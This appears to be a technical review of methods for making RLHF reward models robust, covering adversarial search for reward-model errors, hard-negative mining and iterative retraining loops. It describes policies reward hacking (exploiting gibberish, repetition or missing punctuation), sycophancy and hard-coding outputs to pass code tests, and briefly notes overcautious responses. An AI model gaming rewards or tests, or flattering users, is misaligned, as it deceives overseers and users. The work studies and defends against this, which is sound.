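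### What the search found

In a gold-reward simulation, Bukharin and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and attacked a target with 8 billion parameters. An attack met their standard test if the target preferred it to another response and the gold model preferred the other response. To meet the strict test, it had to score above average with the target and more than 1.96 standard deviations below average with the gold model. These are the success rates on held-out prompts:

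| Attack | Standard test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |
| Prolonged ordinary policy training | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| TextFooler, which swaps in synonyms | 18.8% | 0% |
| StyleAdv, which rewrites the style | 0% | 0% |
| RRM, which borrows responses to other prompts | 0% | 0% |

TextFooler and StyleAdv are weak baselines because they are designed to preserve a response's meaning, so they can't lower its quality much. Prolonged training is the better comparison because it can produce any text, but it optimizes for high scores rather than for the reward model's mistakes.

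Removing or changing parts of the method lowered its strict success rate on training prompts, which supports the design of the reward. The rate was 92.9% for the full method, 73.3% without the filter, 16.4% when the two reward models had equal weight, and zero without the threshold.

The search also worked on three public reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard benchmark. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the searched response and the judge preferred an ordinary one:

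| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

When humans judged the results, TextFooler and prolonged training succeeded only 13% to 24% of the time. Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model mostly failed on the others, so each reward model needs its own search.

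The 24% in the last column is probably due more to the judge than to the attack. Bukharin and colleagues warn that responses found by search may fool language-model judges as well as reward models, and this judge is from the same Llama family as the target.

### Disagreement between reward models as a guide to quality

The simulation also tested how well disagreement between the two reward models predicts the gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on searched responses. The target's scores were similar in both sets, so a larger disagreement among the searched responses mostly means a lower score from the comparison model. The stronger correlation therefore suggests that the comparison model can detect very bad text, but it doesn't show that the model can rank ordinary answers.

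In a mining loop, disagreement on ordinary rollouts may still help decide what to label, as it did in ActPRM, but it isn't enough to determine the label. Some developers also subtract a penalty for disagreement from the reward during policy training, and Bukharin and colleagues conclude that this may mostly add noise.

### What retraining changed

Bukharin and colleagues tested the repaired reward models by training policies against them. In the simulation, the policies' best gold score was only slightly higher than with ordinary reward models. The main gain was that the gold score did not fall later in training. With real preference data, policies stayed better than the initial model for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary RLHF (rounded to three times in the paper's introduction).

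The repaired model's RewardBench score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, so a developer who judged the repair by benchmark accuracy would hardly have noticed it. RRM, which adds responses from other prompts to the preference data, found no failures when used as an attack but was a strong rival to Adv-RM as a training method. Policies trained with it did well, though they were less stable than with Adv-RM. Some of the protection may therefore come from showing the reward model unfamiliar text of any kind. All the repaired reward models had 8 billion parameters, and the three public models were attacked but never retrained.

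### When both reward models are wrong

If the target and the comparison model both overrate flattery and score a flattering answer at 2, the search reward is 2 − 20 = −18. Training therefore steers the search policy away from flattery and every other mistake that the two models share.

Similar models often share such mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that groups of reward models with separate pretraining runs were harder to exploit than groups that differed only in fine-tuning, but some exploits still worked on every member of a group. The two models in the Adv-RM simulation differed only in the order of their training data, so they probably shared many errors.

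Adding more reward models of the same kind wouldn't help. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy trained on the average score of $n$ reward models approaches the best policy for the average they converge to as $n$ grows, with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. That limiting average equals the gold reward if the models' errors cancel out, but it keeps any bias the models share, so the policy would converge to the best policy for a biased reward.

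*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares Adv-RM with a search that needs no comparison model. The search trains a policy called the Hacker to get high scores from the target while evading the Auditor, a small classifier that reads the target's internal activations. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing visible code tests by tricks such as hard-coding the outputs.

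| Training | Sycophancy | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| PPO with several reward models averaged | 49.8% | 40.6% |
| PPO with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| PPO with a reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| PPO with the Auditor reducing suspicious rewards | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Adv-RM reduced both problems, but only by 2 to 4 points more than simple averaging. Beigi and colleagues attribute what remained to biases that both reward models had learned from the same data. A flattering answer reads like ordinary text, so the two models have no particular reason to disagree about it. Retraining on the Hacker's responses did somewhat better, which supports this explanation. However, the developers of the Hacker method ran this comparison and may have tuned their own method more carefully.

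The comparison model can also score a good response too low. With $\lambda$ at 10, lowering its score by one point adds ten times as much to the search policy's reward as raising the target's score by one point, so the search policy has a strong incentive to find such responses. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a similar failure in Rainbow Teaming, an automated search for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely. The search used a reward model to judge the results, and ended up favouring prompts that made the reward model mistake safe responses for unsafe ones.

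In about a fifth of the pairs for Adv-RM's 340-billion-parameter target, human judges did not confirm that the searched response was worse. Some of those pairs may have been ties, but adding them all to the training data would have introduced false negatives. A person could check a sample of the 1,000 pairs in a day or two, which seems a small effort compared with hundreds of GPU hours.

### REFORM's search, one token at a time

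Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, dispense with the comparison model and let the target guide the search for its own mistakes. Their method, REFORM, starts from a policy trained on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write bad responses. As this policy writes, REFORM takes its $k$ most probable next tokens at each position and picks the token $v$ with the highest value of

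$$r_\theta\big(x, [y_{<i}, v]\big) + \alpha \log \pi^-\big(v \mid x, y_{<i}\big)$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far, $\pi^-$ is the reversed policy and $\alpha$ sets how much fluency counts. Suppose three candidate tokens would bring the reward model's score to 0.2, 0.9 and 1.1, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.01. With $\alpha = 0.5$, their values are −0.06, 0.30 and −1.20. REFORM picks the token scoring 0.9, because the one scoring 1.1 is too improbable to read naturally.

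REFORM also uses the same procedure in reverse, picking low-scoring tokens from a well-behaved policy to produce good responses that the reward model underrates. Adv-RM doesn't search for such responses. The reward model was built to score complete responses, so its scores for unfinished ones are only a rough guide in either direction.

Pathmanathan and Huang apply the search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, reasoning that these have the most influence on what a reward model learns. These are easy pairs, unlike the ones hard-negative mining selects, and a pair with a margin of 5 has a gradient weight of only 0.007. REFORM makes them hard by replacing one response and keeping the result only if the reward model now ranks the pair in the wrong order, which raises the weight above 0.5. A new reward model then trains on the original and added pairs together. The added pairs enlarged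 Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless dataset by a tenth, from 42,537 pairs to 46,790.

The retrained models handled padding, repetition and misspelt harmful words better on average, but handled capitalised harmful words slightly worse. Accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the Anthropic data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another safety dataset, BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs in each, the standard error is about 2 points, so both drops could be noise. Policies trained on the new rewards were about as fluent and somewhat less harmful. But the PPO runs stopped early, so they don't show whether REFORM delays reward hacking in a long run.

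The search was less impressive at mining hard negatives, because random edits and prompted rewrites found overrated bad responses about as well. Its clear advantage over them was in finding underrated good responses. The labels also depend on which policy wrote the text, and a reversed policy sometimes writes something harmless. Pathmanathan and Huang used GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 to check for this in their evaluation, but they trained on the search results without relabelling them, although they recommend relabelling in practice.

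REFORM finds examples but doesn't explain them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of a reward model's preferences and tests them on altered responses. From 50 pairs, it identified six likely biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration and for prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning on data built from such biases improved three reward models on two tests of bias.

### Rewarding plausible reasoning with wrong answers

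A search policy needs neither a comparison model nor a reversed one when answers can be checked. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* trains a 7-billion-parameter model to write plausible wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The model receives 1 point for a wrong answer in the correct format, plus a bonus for a high reward-model score and another for coherent reasoning as rated by a language-model judge. A correct answer receives only the coherence bonus. The reward-model score is first rounded to a few fixed levels so that tiny increases don't raise the search policy's reward.

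The reward model ranked 98.9% of ordinary pairs of right and wrong solutions correctly, but the search still found convincing wrong solutions. In one example, the model scored a wrong solution 3.34 and a correct one 3.21. Wrong solutions from ordinary sampling mostly had logical errors, while those found by the search more often applied a false fact or theorem within a coherent argument.

These solutions would make good hard negatives for the reward model that overrated them, but the paper uses them to train policies with DPO, so its results don't show how they would affect a reward model. The abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03 points over models already trained with reinforcement learning. In the results table, the 7-billion-parameter model scores 39.89 with the new negatives and 39.43 with reinforcement learning alone, a gain of 0.46. The 2.03 figure matches the gap to a different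 baseline, which adds fine-tuning on wrong solutions. Two other models gained 0.55 and 0.24. Training on wrong answers from ordinary sampling made all three models worse than reinforcement learning alone.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) does train the reward model on such negatives. A generator rewrites a correct step of a solution. It earns 1 point if the new step is wrong and the process reward model accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the reward model rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The process reward model trains half on correct steps and half on wrong ones from current and past generators. On a dice problem, the generator's errors progressed from miscounting the odd faces to taking a plain average of probabilities where a weighted average was needed.

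Juneja and colleagues report that guiding language models with the resulting reward model raised accuracy by 3.4 points over the strongest baseline, but a simple average of the published benchmark scores gives a gain of 2.3 points. An automatic rule judges whether each rewritten step is wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution. The rule could therefore label a valid step as a mistake if it takes a different route.

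### When the search finds nothing

Adv-RM stops when its own attack fails, but a different attack might still succeed. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found that training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others. For example, resistance to swapped words did not carry over well to unrelated sentences inserted into a response. Combining several kinds of training worked better. They also point out that the Adv-RM experiments did not include standard attacks on the repaired reward models.

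The amount of search matters as well as the variety of attacks. For word-level edits, Tamber and colleagues tried up to 256 candidates at each of 512 steps, or up to about 131,000 for a single response, because smaller searches made the models look misleadingly robust. Kirchner and colleagues found that the outcome can depend heavily on the verifier and the attack. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, none of their three attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the initial round. With a thousandth of the compute, two of the attacks kept succeeding until the fourth round. They describe their set of attacks as "far from complete".

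A reward model can pass a mild test and still fail badly when a policy is trained against it. *Reward Under Attack* (Mahoney, Keutzer and Gholami, 2026) found that superficial changes of style moved the scores of process reward models by less than 0.1. Policies trained against these models on competition mathematics earned rewards above 0.9 but solved fewer than 4% of the problems.

The search policy's ability also limits which mistakes it can find. Juneja and colleagues found that their reward model repeatedly accepted solutions that used a theorem without checking its conditions, such as one that applied the alternating series test to a series that doesn't alternate. They suspect that their generator was too weak to write convincing errors of this kind, so the reward model had hardly seen any. Enlarging the generator from 8 to 13 billion parameters helped more than enlarging the reward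 model by the same amount.

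## How does a mining loop run from round to round?

Hard negatives help only after the reward model has trained on them, and by then the policy has usually changed. Developers therefore have to decide how often to retrain, how much old data to keep, and which version of the policy to train next. The best evidence favours keeping all the data and restarting the policy from its original version each round. Most of this evidence comes from loops that label ordinary samples from the current policy, so it is more about how to run the loop than how to choose negatives.

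### Labels that arrive during training

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version of the loop, which trained policies to play video games and control simulated robots. The policy acted, people compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and a reward model learned from the comparisons. All three processes ran at the same time. To choose pairs for comparison, the system drew ten times as many as it needed and kept those on which three reward models disagreed most. On some tasks, this rule did worse than choosing pairs at random.

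Christiano and colleagues also tested a version that collected labels only at the beginning of training, and it performed poorly. In the game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies repeated the same moves indefinitely. The reward model had learned part of the true reward, and the policy maximised that part. A program supplied the labels from the game's real score, so labelling mistakes can't explain the failure.

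The full system requested labels at a rate that fell by about half each time the number of time steps doubled, so it collected about as many labels between steps 1 million and 2 million as between steps 2 million and 4 million. The reward model needs to be reasonably good from the start, but it also needs some later labels for situations that the early policy never reached.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* applied the same idea to language models, with an explicit schedule. Before the policy writes its $n$th training response, the labellers must have supplied

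$$l(n) = N_0 + (N_r - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right)$$

labels. Here $N_0$ is the number of labels collected before policy training, $N_r$ is the final number, and $N_\pi$ is the total number of training responses, which was 2 million. Halfway through training, the large bracket equals $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$, so three quarters of the later labels are already in. If the labellers fell behind schedule, policy training paused until they caught up.

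The reward model was trained once before policy training and 19 more times during it, at equal intervals in the number of labels collected. Each time, it started again from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. Labels arrived fastest at the beginning, so the early retrainings were closer together. If the retrainings divided the labels collected after the initial training into 20 equal parts, the first came after 2.5% of the training responses and the last after 78%, and the policy trained against a fixed reward model for the remaining 22%.

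The OpenAI team compared this online policy with an offline one, whose reward model learned only from the original model's samples. Each had 60,000 labels for summarisation and 5,000 for continuing a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. People preferred the online policy's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its results table, which lists 65% for news articles. On the style tasks the two policies were about equal. People preferred the online policy 50% of the time for cheerfulness and 52% for descriptiveness.

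Even the lower figure for summaries is a sizeable preference, but it may be partly due to chance. In the same table, a policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 on only 40% of Reddit posts. More labels should not make a policy worse, so differences between training runs are probably large. Labellers also tended to reward copied sentences, which complicates any comparison of summaries. The style tasks may have been easy enough to learn without later labels. Offline policies trained with 5,000 and 20,000 labels did about equally well on them.

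Collecting labels continuously also caused practical problems. A bug in labelling, reward-model training or policy training stopped all three. The labelling company checked its workers with test questions built from the original model's samples, and as the policy changed, workers could tell these from the real questions. By the time the company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. The team concluded that it would be better to collect a batch of labels, train the reward model on them, and freeze it while the policy trains before collecting the next batch.

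### Weekly rounds

Anthropic ran a loop of this kind with a 52-billion-parameter model. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores and suspected a lack of data there. They therefore had crowdworkers chat with their best policy and compare pairs of its responses, which policy training had already pushed towards the top of the score range. The researchers added these comparisons to their existing data, trained a new reward model and a new policy, and repeated the cycle about once a week.

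This procedure collects labels where hard negatives are likely, although it also collects many good responses. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so each round might cover a narrower range than the last. To counter this, Bai and colleagues simultaneously deployed policies from different rounds and different points in training.

Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of test pairs from the earliest models, 70% from a form of best-of-$n$ sampling, and 67% from the online policies. They attribute the decline to better responses, since two good answers are harder to rank than a good one and a bad one. A developer who tracks accuracy on each new batch should therefore expect it to fall somewhat even when the loop is working.

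Crowdworkers preferred the online policies to earlier ones, but the online policies were trained with about 20% more data and better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test. They trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons of early models, and another using the same total, with about 15,000 each from the early models, best-of-$n$ sampling and the online policies. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Fresh data evidently helped for reasons other than its quantity, but the improvement can't all be attributed to data from the online policies, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-$n$ sampling.

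The loop worked less well for harmful requests. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and, at each turn, chose the more harmful of two. Conversations therefore continued from bad replies, and the data contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. Earlier in the project, many policies gave exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user mentioned being unhappy. Training on more helpfulness prompts partly solved this. A loop that mines only bad responses could cause the same problem, because the reward model would learn which responses to penalize but not what a good alternative looks like.

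Meta's loop for its Llama 2 chat models was much larger, with more than 1.4 million human comparisons collected in weekly batches. *Llama 2* (2023) warns that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" when it hasn't seen the latest policy's responses. Meta therefore gathered new comparisons from the latest models before each round of tuning. It trained five successive versions of the policy and held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch for testing.

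Up to the third version, each policy trained only on samples from the version before it. The third version was better overall but worse at writing rhyming poems. The developers then added the best samples from all earlier versions, which they say solved the problem, although they give no figures. The policy's forgetting doesn't prove that a reward model would forget in the same way. The developers kept older public preference data in the reward models' training mixture, saw no harm from it, and thought it might help prevent reward hacking.

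The sampling temperature, which controls how random a policy's responses are, also had to change as training went on. After reinforcement learning, the best value was 1.2 to 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 responses and keeping the highest-scoring one. A mining loop may need a similar adjustment, since a policy that has become less varied will otherwise produce fewer kinds of mistakes for the reward model to learn from.

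Some loops keep the same reward model throughout. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, could not afford human labels for every round, so they trained a preference model once on public datasets. In each round, they used it to label new samples from the policy, then trained the policy on those samples with DPO. This kept the policy's training data current but did not correct the preference model's mistakes. The preference model chose correctly on only 65.8% of the difficult chat pairs in RewardBench, and a mining loop collects many pairs like these.

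### Dataset aggregation in imitation learning

Part of the case for keeping old data comes from the theory of imitation learning. Suppose a program learns to steer a car by copying an expert. It trains on the situations the expert met, but a small mistake may take it too close to the kerb, where the expert never was, and it is then more likely to make another. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that if the program errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the expert's situations, its total loss over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$.

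Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Let the current program drive, and record the situations it meets.
2. Ask the expert what to do in each one.
3. Add the answers to all the earlier data.
4. Train a new program on the whole dataset, and repeat.

After enough rounds, the cost satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ is the best program from the series and $\pi^*$ is the expert. $u$ limits how much one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single program on the situations met across all $N$ rounds. When $u$ is constant, doubling the task length $T$ doubles the main term but quadruples $T^2\epsilon$.

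In a mining loop, the reward model corresponds to DAgger's learner, the label source to the expert, and the policy's responses to the situations. DAgger's guarantee relies on training on all the data collected so far, which supports doing the same with preference pairs. The guarantee applies to the best program in the series, which may not be the last, so developers have reason to keep earlier reward models and policies and compare them before discarding any.

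The comparison is limited because training in effect steers a policy toward the reward model's mistakes, whereas a car doesn't seek out situations where its driver makes mistakes. The policy's responses can also change abruptly when the scores change. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) discusses this using performative prediction, the theory of models that affect the data they later have to predict. A reward model is "performatively stable" if training a policy against it, and then retraining it on that policy's responses, gives the same reward model back. Repeated retraining is sure to reach a stable reward model only under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model has only a small effect on the policy's responses.

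Policy training can easily break this condition. Under the KL-penalised objective, raising one response's score by $\delta$ multiplies its odds against another response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ in the optimal policy. Wolf and colleagues used $\beta = 0.0001$, so a change of 0.01 would multiply the odds by $e^{100}$ if training ran to the optimum. Real training stops long before that, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the loop will settle.

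### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues also made the most systematic comparison of ways to run the loop. Their policy was Pythia 410M, and their main reward models had only 70 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new reward model on them and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every setting with eight random seeds and one with four.

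| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which preference data to use | Latest round, an equal sample from every round, or everything | Everything was best |
| Which reward models to use | Newest, average or lowest score of all, or averaged weights | Little difference with 70 million parameters |
| Where the policy starts | Original policy, an interpolated policy, or the last policy | The original policy was most reliable |

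Every method of combining data did much better than a single round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the original, but in the fourth round it stayed positive. Keeping all the data worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

But the reward model trained on everything also had more data, with 4,000 pairs by the fourth round compared with 1,000 for each of the other two. The equal sample is a better test of whether old pairs are useful in themselves, because it replaces some new pairs with old ones and keeps the total the same. It did only slightly better than the latest round alone, so most of the advantage of keeping everything probably came from having four times as many pairs. The old pairs are still worth keeping for that reason, since their labels are already paid for.

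Reusing old reward models helped less than reusing old data. Averaging the scores or the weights of all the reward models worked about as well as using the newest one. With 160 million parameters, however, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score from any reward model improved results a great deal, bringing them close to those from keeping all the data. Both methods require every reward model to score every response, so they become slower with each round.

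The choice of starting policy mattered most when an earlier round had overoptimised. Continuing from the last policy keeps the gains from earlier training, but also any faults it has learned. Wolf and colleagues found that these runs overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Their responses had also become less varied, leaving little variety for further training to use. Runs that sampled old data in the same way but restarted from the original policy improved in every round.

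Interpolation is a compromise between these options. If a round starts with weights $\theta_{\text{start}}$ and ends with $\theta_{\text{end}}$, the next round starts from

$$(1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{end}}$$

With $\eta = 0.5$, the new starting point is halfway between the two. This method improved steadily from round to round, and improved more with the larger reward model, but it could not recover runs that had overoptimised badly. After four rounds it still performed worse than restarting. Wolf and colleagues think it might catch up given more rounds, since a policy that always restarts can't build on its earlier training.

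For most methods the gains became small after three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth, whichever options they chose.

### Comparing whole distributions of scores

Researchers usually detect overoptimisation by comparing the average score from the reward model with the average gold score. An average can hide a group of very bad responses, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions. They rescaled both sets of scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

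$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are random scores from the reward model, and $b$ and $b'$ are random gold scores. The function $k$ measures the similarity of two scores, which is 1 when they are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. If the distributions are the same, scores are as similar across the two sets as within each set, and the result is zero.

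For example, suppose the reward model scores half of the responses 1 and the other half −1, while the gold model scores three quarters of the responses 0.58 and the rest −1.73. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so they can't be distinguished by mean and variance alone. With $k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$, the squared MMD is 0.12, because the gold scores include a group of very poor responses and the reward model's scores don't.

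In the experiments, the MMD fell at first during each round, then rose as the policy moved far from the original. The rise was fastest in the first round. This agrees with the other results, but the MMD ignores which response received which score. If the reward model swapped the scores of good and bad responses, the two distributions could still match perfectly and the MMD would be zero. The MMD is therefore useful alongside accuracy on labelled pairs, but a poor substitute for it.

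### How far the small experiments generalise

The small size of the models limits these conclusions. Going from 70 to 160 million parameters changed how well the combinations of reward models performed, so the ranking of those combinations could change again with billions of parameters. The KL penalty was also so weak that policies drifted hundreds of nats from where they started. A developer who stops after 20 nats would probably have fewer ruined policies to recover from, so restarting might matter less. Wolf and colleagues also labelled every pair they sampled. Selecting hard negatives could make each round more valuable, or it could make the old data more important as a source of easy pairs.

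Larger projects have made similar choices, usually without testing the alternatives. Anthropic trained new models in each round, and the Llama 2 developers started each new version from the base model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study from Google DeepMind, included a loop that keeps all the data and restarts both the reward model and the policy every time. The study used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a judge based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

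Their loop retrained after every 400 batches of 64 comparisons (25,600 labels), or about eight rounds for 200,000 labels. They note that shorter intervals give better results but that retraining everything soon takes too much compute. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, eight rounds on a growing dataset take 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 units of work, 4.5 times the 8 units needed to train once on all the data. Halving the interval raises this to 8.5 times. Asghari and colleagues' most efficient method avoids this extra work by adjusting the reward model after every batch.

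*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent example with real users, in which Meta built 15 successive versions of a model for chatting with fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each cycle, Meta collected conversations with the current version, had annotators compare responses, trained 70-billion-parameter reward models and then trained the next policy. The project ran from January 2024 to September 2025, averaging a new version about every six weeks.

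Nie and colleagues tested eight versions on randomly chosen groups of users for seven days each, and seven of the versions increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in what they call engagement breadth and 19.4% in engagement depth. Over the project, the share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. A long loop can therefore keep improving a large model on the measures its developers chose. However, each version also had new fine-tuning data and other changes, so we can't tell how much retraining the reward model contributed. Higher engagement also doesn't necessarily mean better conversations.

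Some of the project's precautions would suit a mining loop. Nie and colleagues removed pairs whose responses differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not rely on these features. They also trained a second reward model that reads both responses together, and used it to evaluate policies but not to train them. But it learned from the same preference data, so it could share some of the first model's mistakes.

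### Choosing the interval between rounds

More frequent rounds give a policy less time to exploit each reward model, but every round costs money. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, a day of computing cost about $25, and 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Computing for a large language model costs far more, as do labels from experts.

Gao and colleagues predict that using $k$ successive reward models adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. A developer can use this prediction to compare costs and benefits. In the earlier example, with $b = 0.5$ and $d = 7.4$, a single reward model ends with a gold score of zero. Suppose that each round costs $8,000, including $5,000 for 5,000 labels, and that the developer would pay $10,000 for one extra point of gold score. All these figures are invented.

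| Rounds | Distance per round | Final gold score | Value | Cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0 | $0 | $8,000 | −$8,000 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 2.6 | $25,600 | $16,000 | $9,600 |
| 4 | 1.85 | 5.1 | $51,300 | $32,000 | $19,300 |
| 5 | 1.48 | 6.0 | $59,500 | $40,000 | $19,500 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 7.7 | $76,900 | $64,000 | $12,900 |

Five rounds are best, but four are almost as good and cost $8,000 less. In general, if a point of gold score is worth $v$ and a round costs $c$, the best number of rounds is about

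$$k^* = \frac{v\,b\,d}{c}$$

which is 4.6 in this case. With five rounds, the developer would collect new labels whenever the policy had moved $1.48^2 \approx 2.2$ nats from where the round began. If a round cost half as much, the best number would be about nine.

Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the distance per round becomes very small, so it can't justify hundreds of tiny rounds. Retraining doesn't change the coefficient $a$, which includes the loss from ordinary random errors in the scores. And if the developer collects fewer labels per round in order to run more rounds, the reward models will be less accurate and $b$ will change.

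A bigger problem is that the formula assumes each round continues from the previous policy, whereas Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting. A restarted policy has to cover the whole distance again, so each round needs more policy training than the last. The benefit of another round then comes from a better reward model, and Aouad and colleagues' bound suggests how that benefit might shrink as data accumulate. When there are many relevant pairs, doubling the data supports about 0.69 more nats of useful movement, going from two rounds of data to three adds 0.41, and going from three to four adds 0.29. The bound doesn't account for choosing pairs by their scores, but it fits the small gains that Wolf and colleagues saw after the third round. With restarts, three or four rounds seem a sensible first plan.

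A developer can also use the policy's behaviour to decide when to start the next round. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of them. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit it. This would be a good moment to stop and collect new labels. Comparing the two scores won't reveal mistakes that both reward models learned, so it is worth also having people label a few hundred of the newest responses, which can be added to the next round's training data.

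## What happens when the reward model is updated throughout policy training?

Some recent methods update the reward model at every training step, or every few steps, so that the policy has little time to exploit any one mistake. In an experiment called Cooper, these updates prevented the training collapse that occurred with a fixed reward model, but the policy finished only half a point ahead of one trained with a simple answer checker. Some of these methods also take training labels from the reward model's own scores, which can reinforce its errors.

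### From rounds to steps

When a loop runs in separate rounds, the policy trains against a frozen reward model until new labels arrive. In a continuous loop, both models train on the same fresh responses before the next step begins. People can't label responses that fast, so the labels must come from a checker, another model or the reward model itself.

Continuous updates to the reward model change the objective that the policy is optimizing. An update can shift all the scores for a prompt by the same amount without affecting the Bradley-Terry loss or the rankings. A rising average score may then mean that the policy has improved or only that the scores have drifted.

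Drift does more harm when the reinforcement learning algorithm uses a learned estimate of the expected score, called the value, as PPO does. Suppose the value for a prompt is 2.0 and two responses score 2.5 and 1.5, so their advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. If a reward model update lowers both scores by 1 before the value estimate adjusts, the advantages become −0.5 and −1.5, and training suppresses the better response too. Algorithms that subtract the average score of the current group avoid this because the average falls with the scores.

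The reward model can also forget what it learned from earlier responses. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping the data from every round, but the continuous methods usually train on only the newest responses. They limit forgetting mainly by updating the reward model very slowly or freezing most of it.

The two models can also adapt to each other's errors. Suppose the reward model overrates a confident tone, so the policy starts to write more confidently. If the reward model's high scores also determine which responses are labeled good, the next update trains it to score confidence even higher. The training curves would look healthy because the policy is producing what the reward model scores highly. Labels from an independent source can interrupt this feedback loop.

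### Cooper's loop

*Cooper* gets its independent labels from Math-Verify, the rule-based answer checker. Each training step goes like this:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each mathematics problem.
2. VerifyRM, a reference-based reward model with 1.5 billion parameters, gives each solution a score between 0 and 1.
3. Cooper picks at random one solution that Math-Verify accepts. This is the positive.
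4. An assistant model rewrites the positive so that it ends in a wrong answer. If Math-Verify still accepts the copy, the assistant tries again. The result is the negative.
5. The policy trains on VerifyRM's scores, and VerifyRM then trains on the new pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

Cooper updates the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a problem yields no valid pair, Cooper leaves it out of the reward-model update.

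Cooper doesn't use Math-Verify's rejections as negatives, since many of them are correct answers. But the same weakness affects the check in step 4, so a copy that is still correct but unusually formatted could pass as a negative.

The experiments used 10,000 problems and two small policies. These are the average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
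|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.93% | 38.50% |
| Fixed VerifyRM | 38.91% | 24.80% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.48% | 42.19% |
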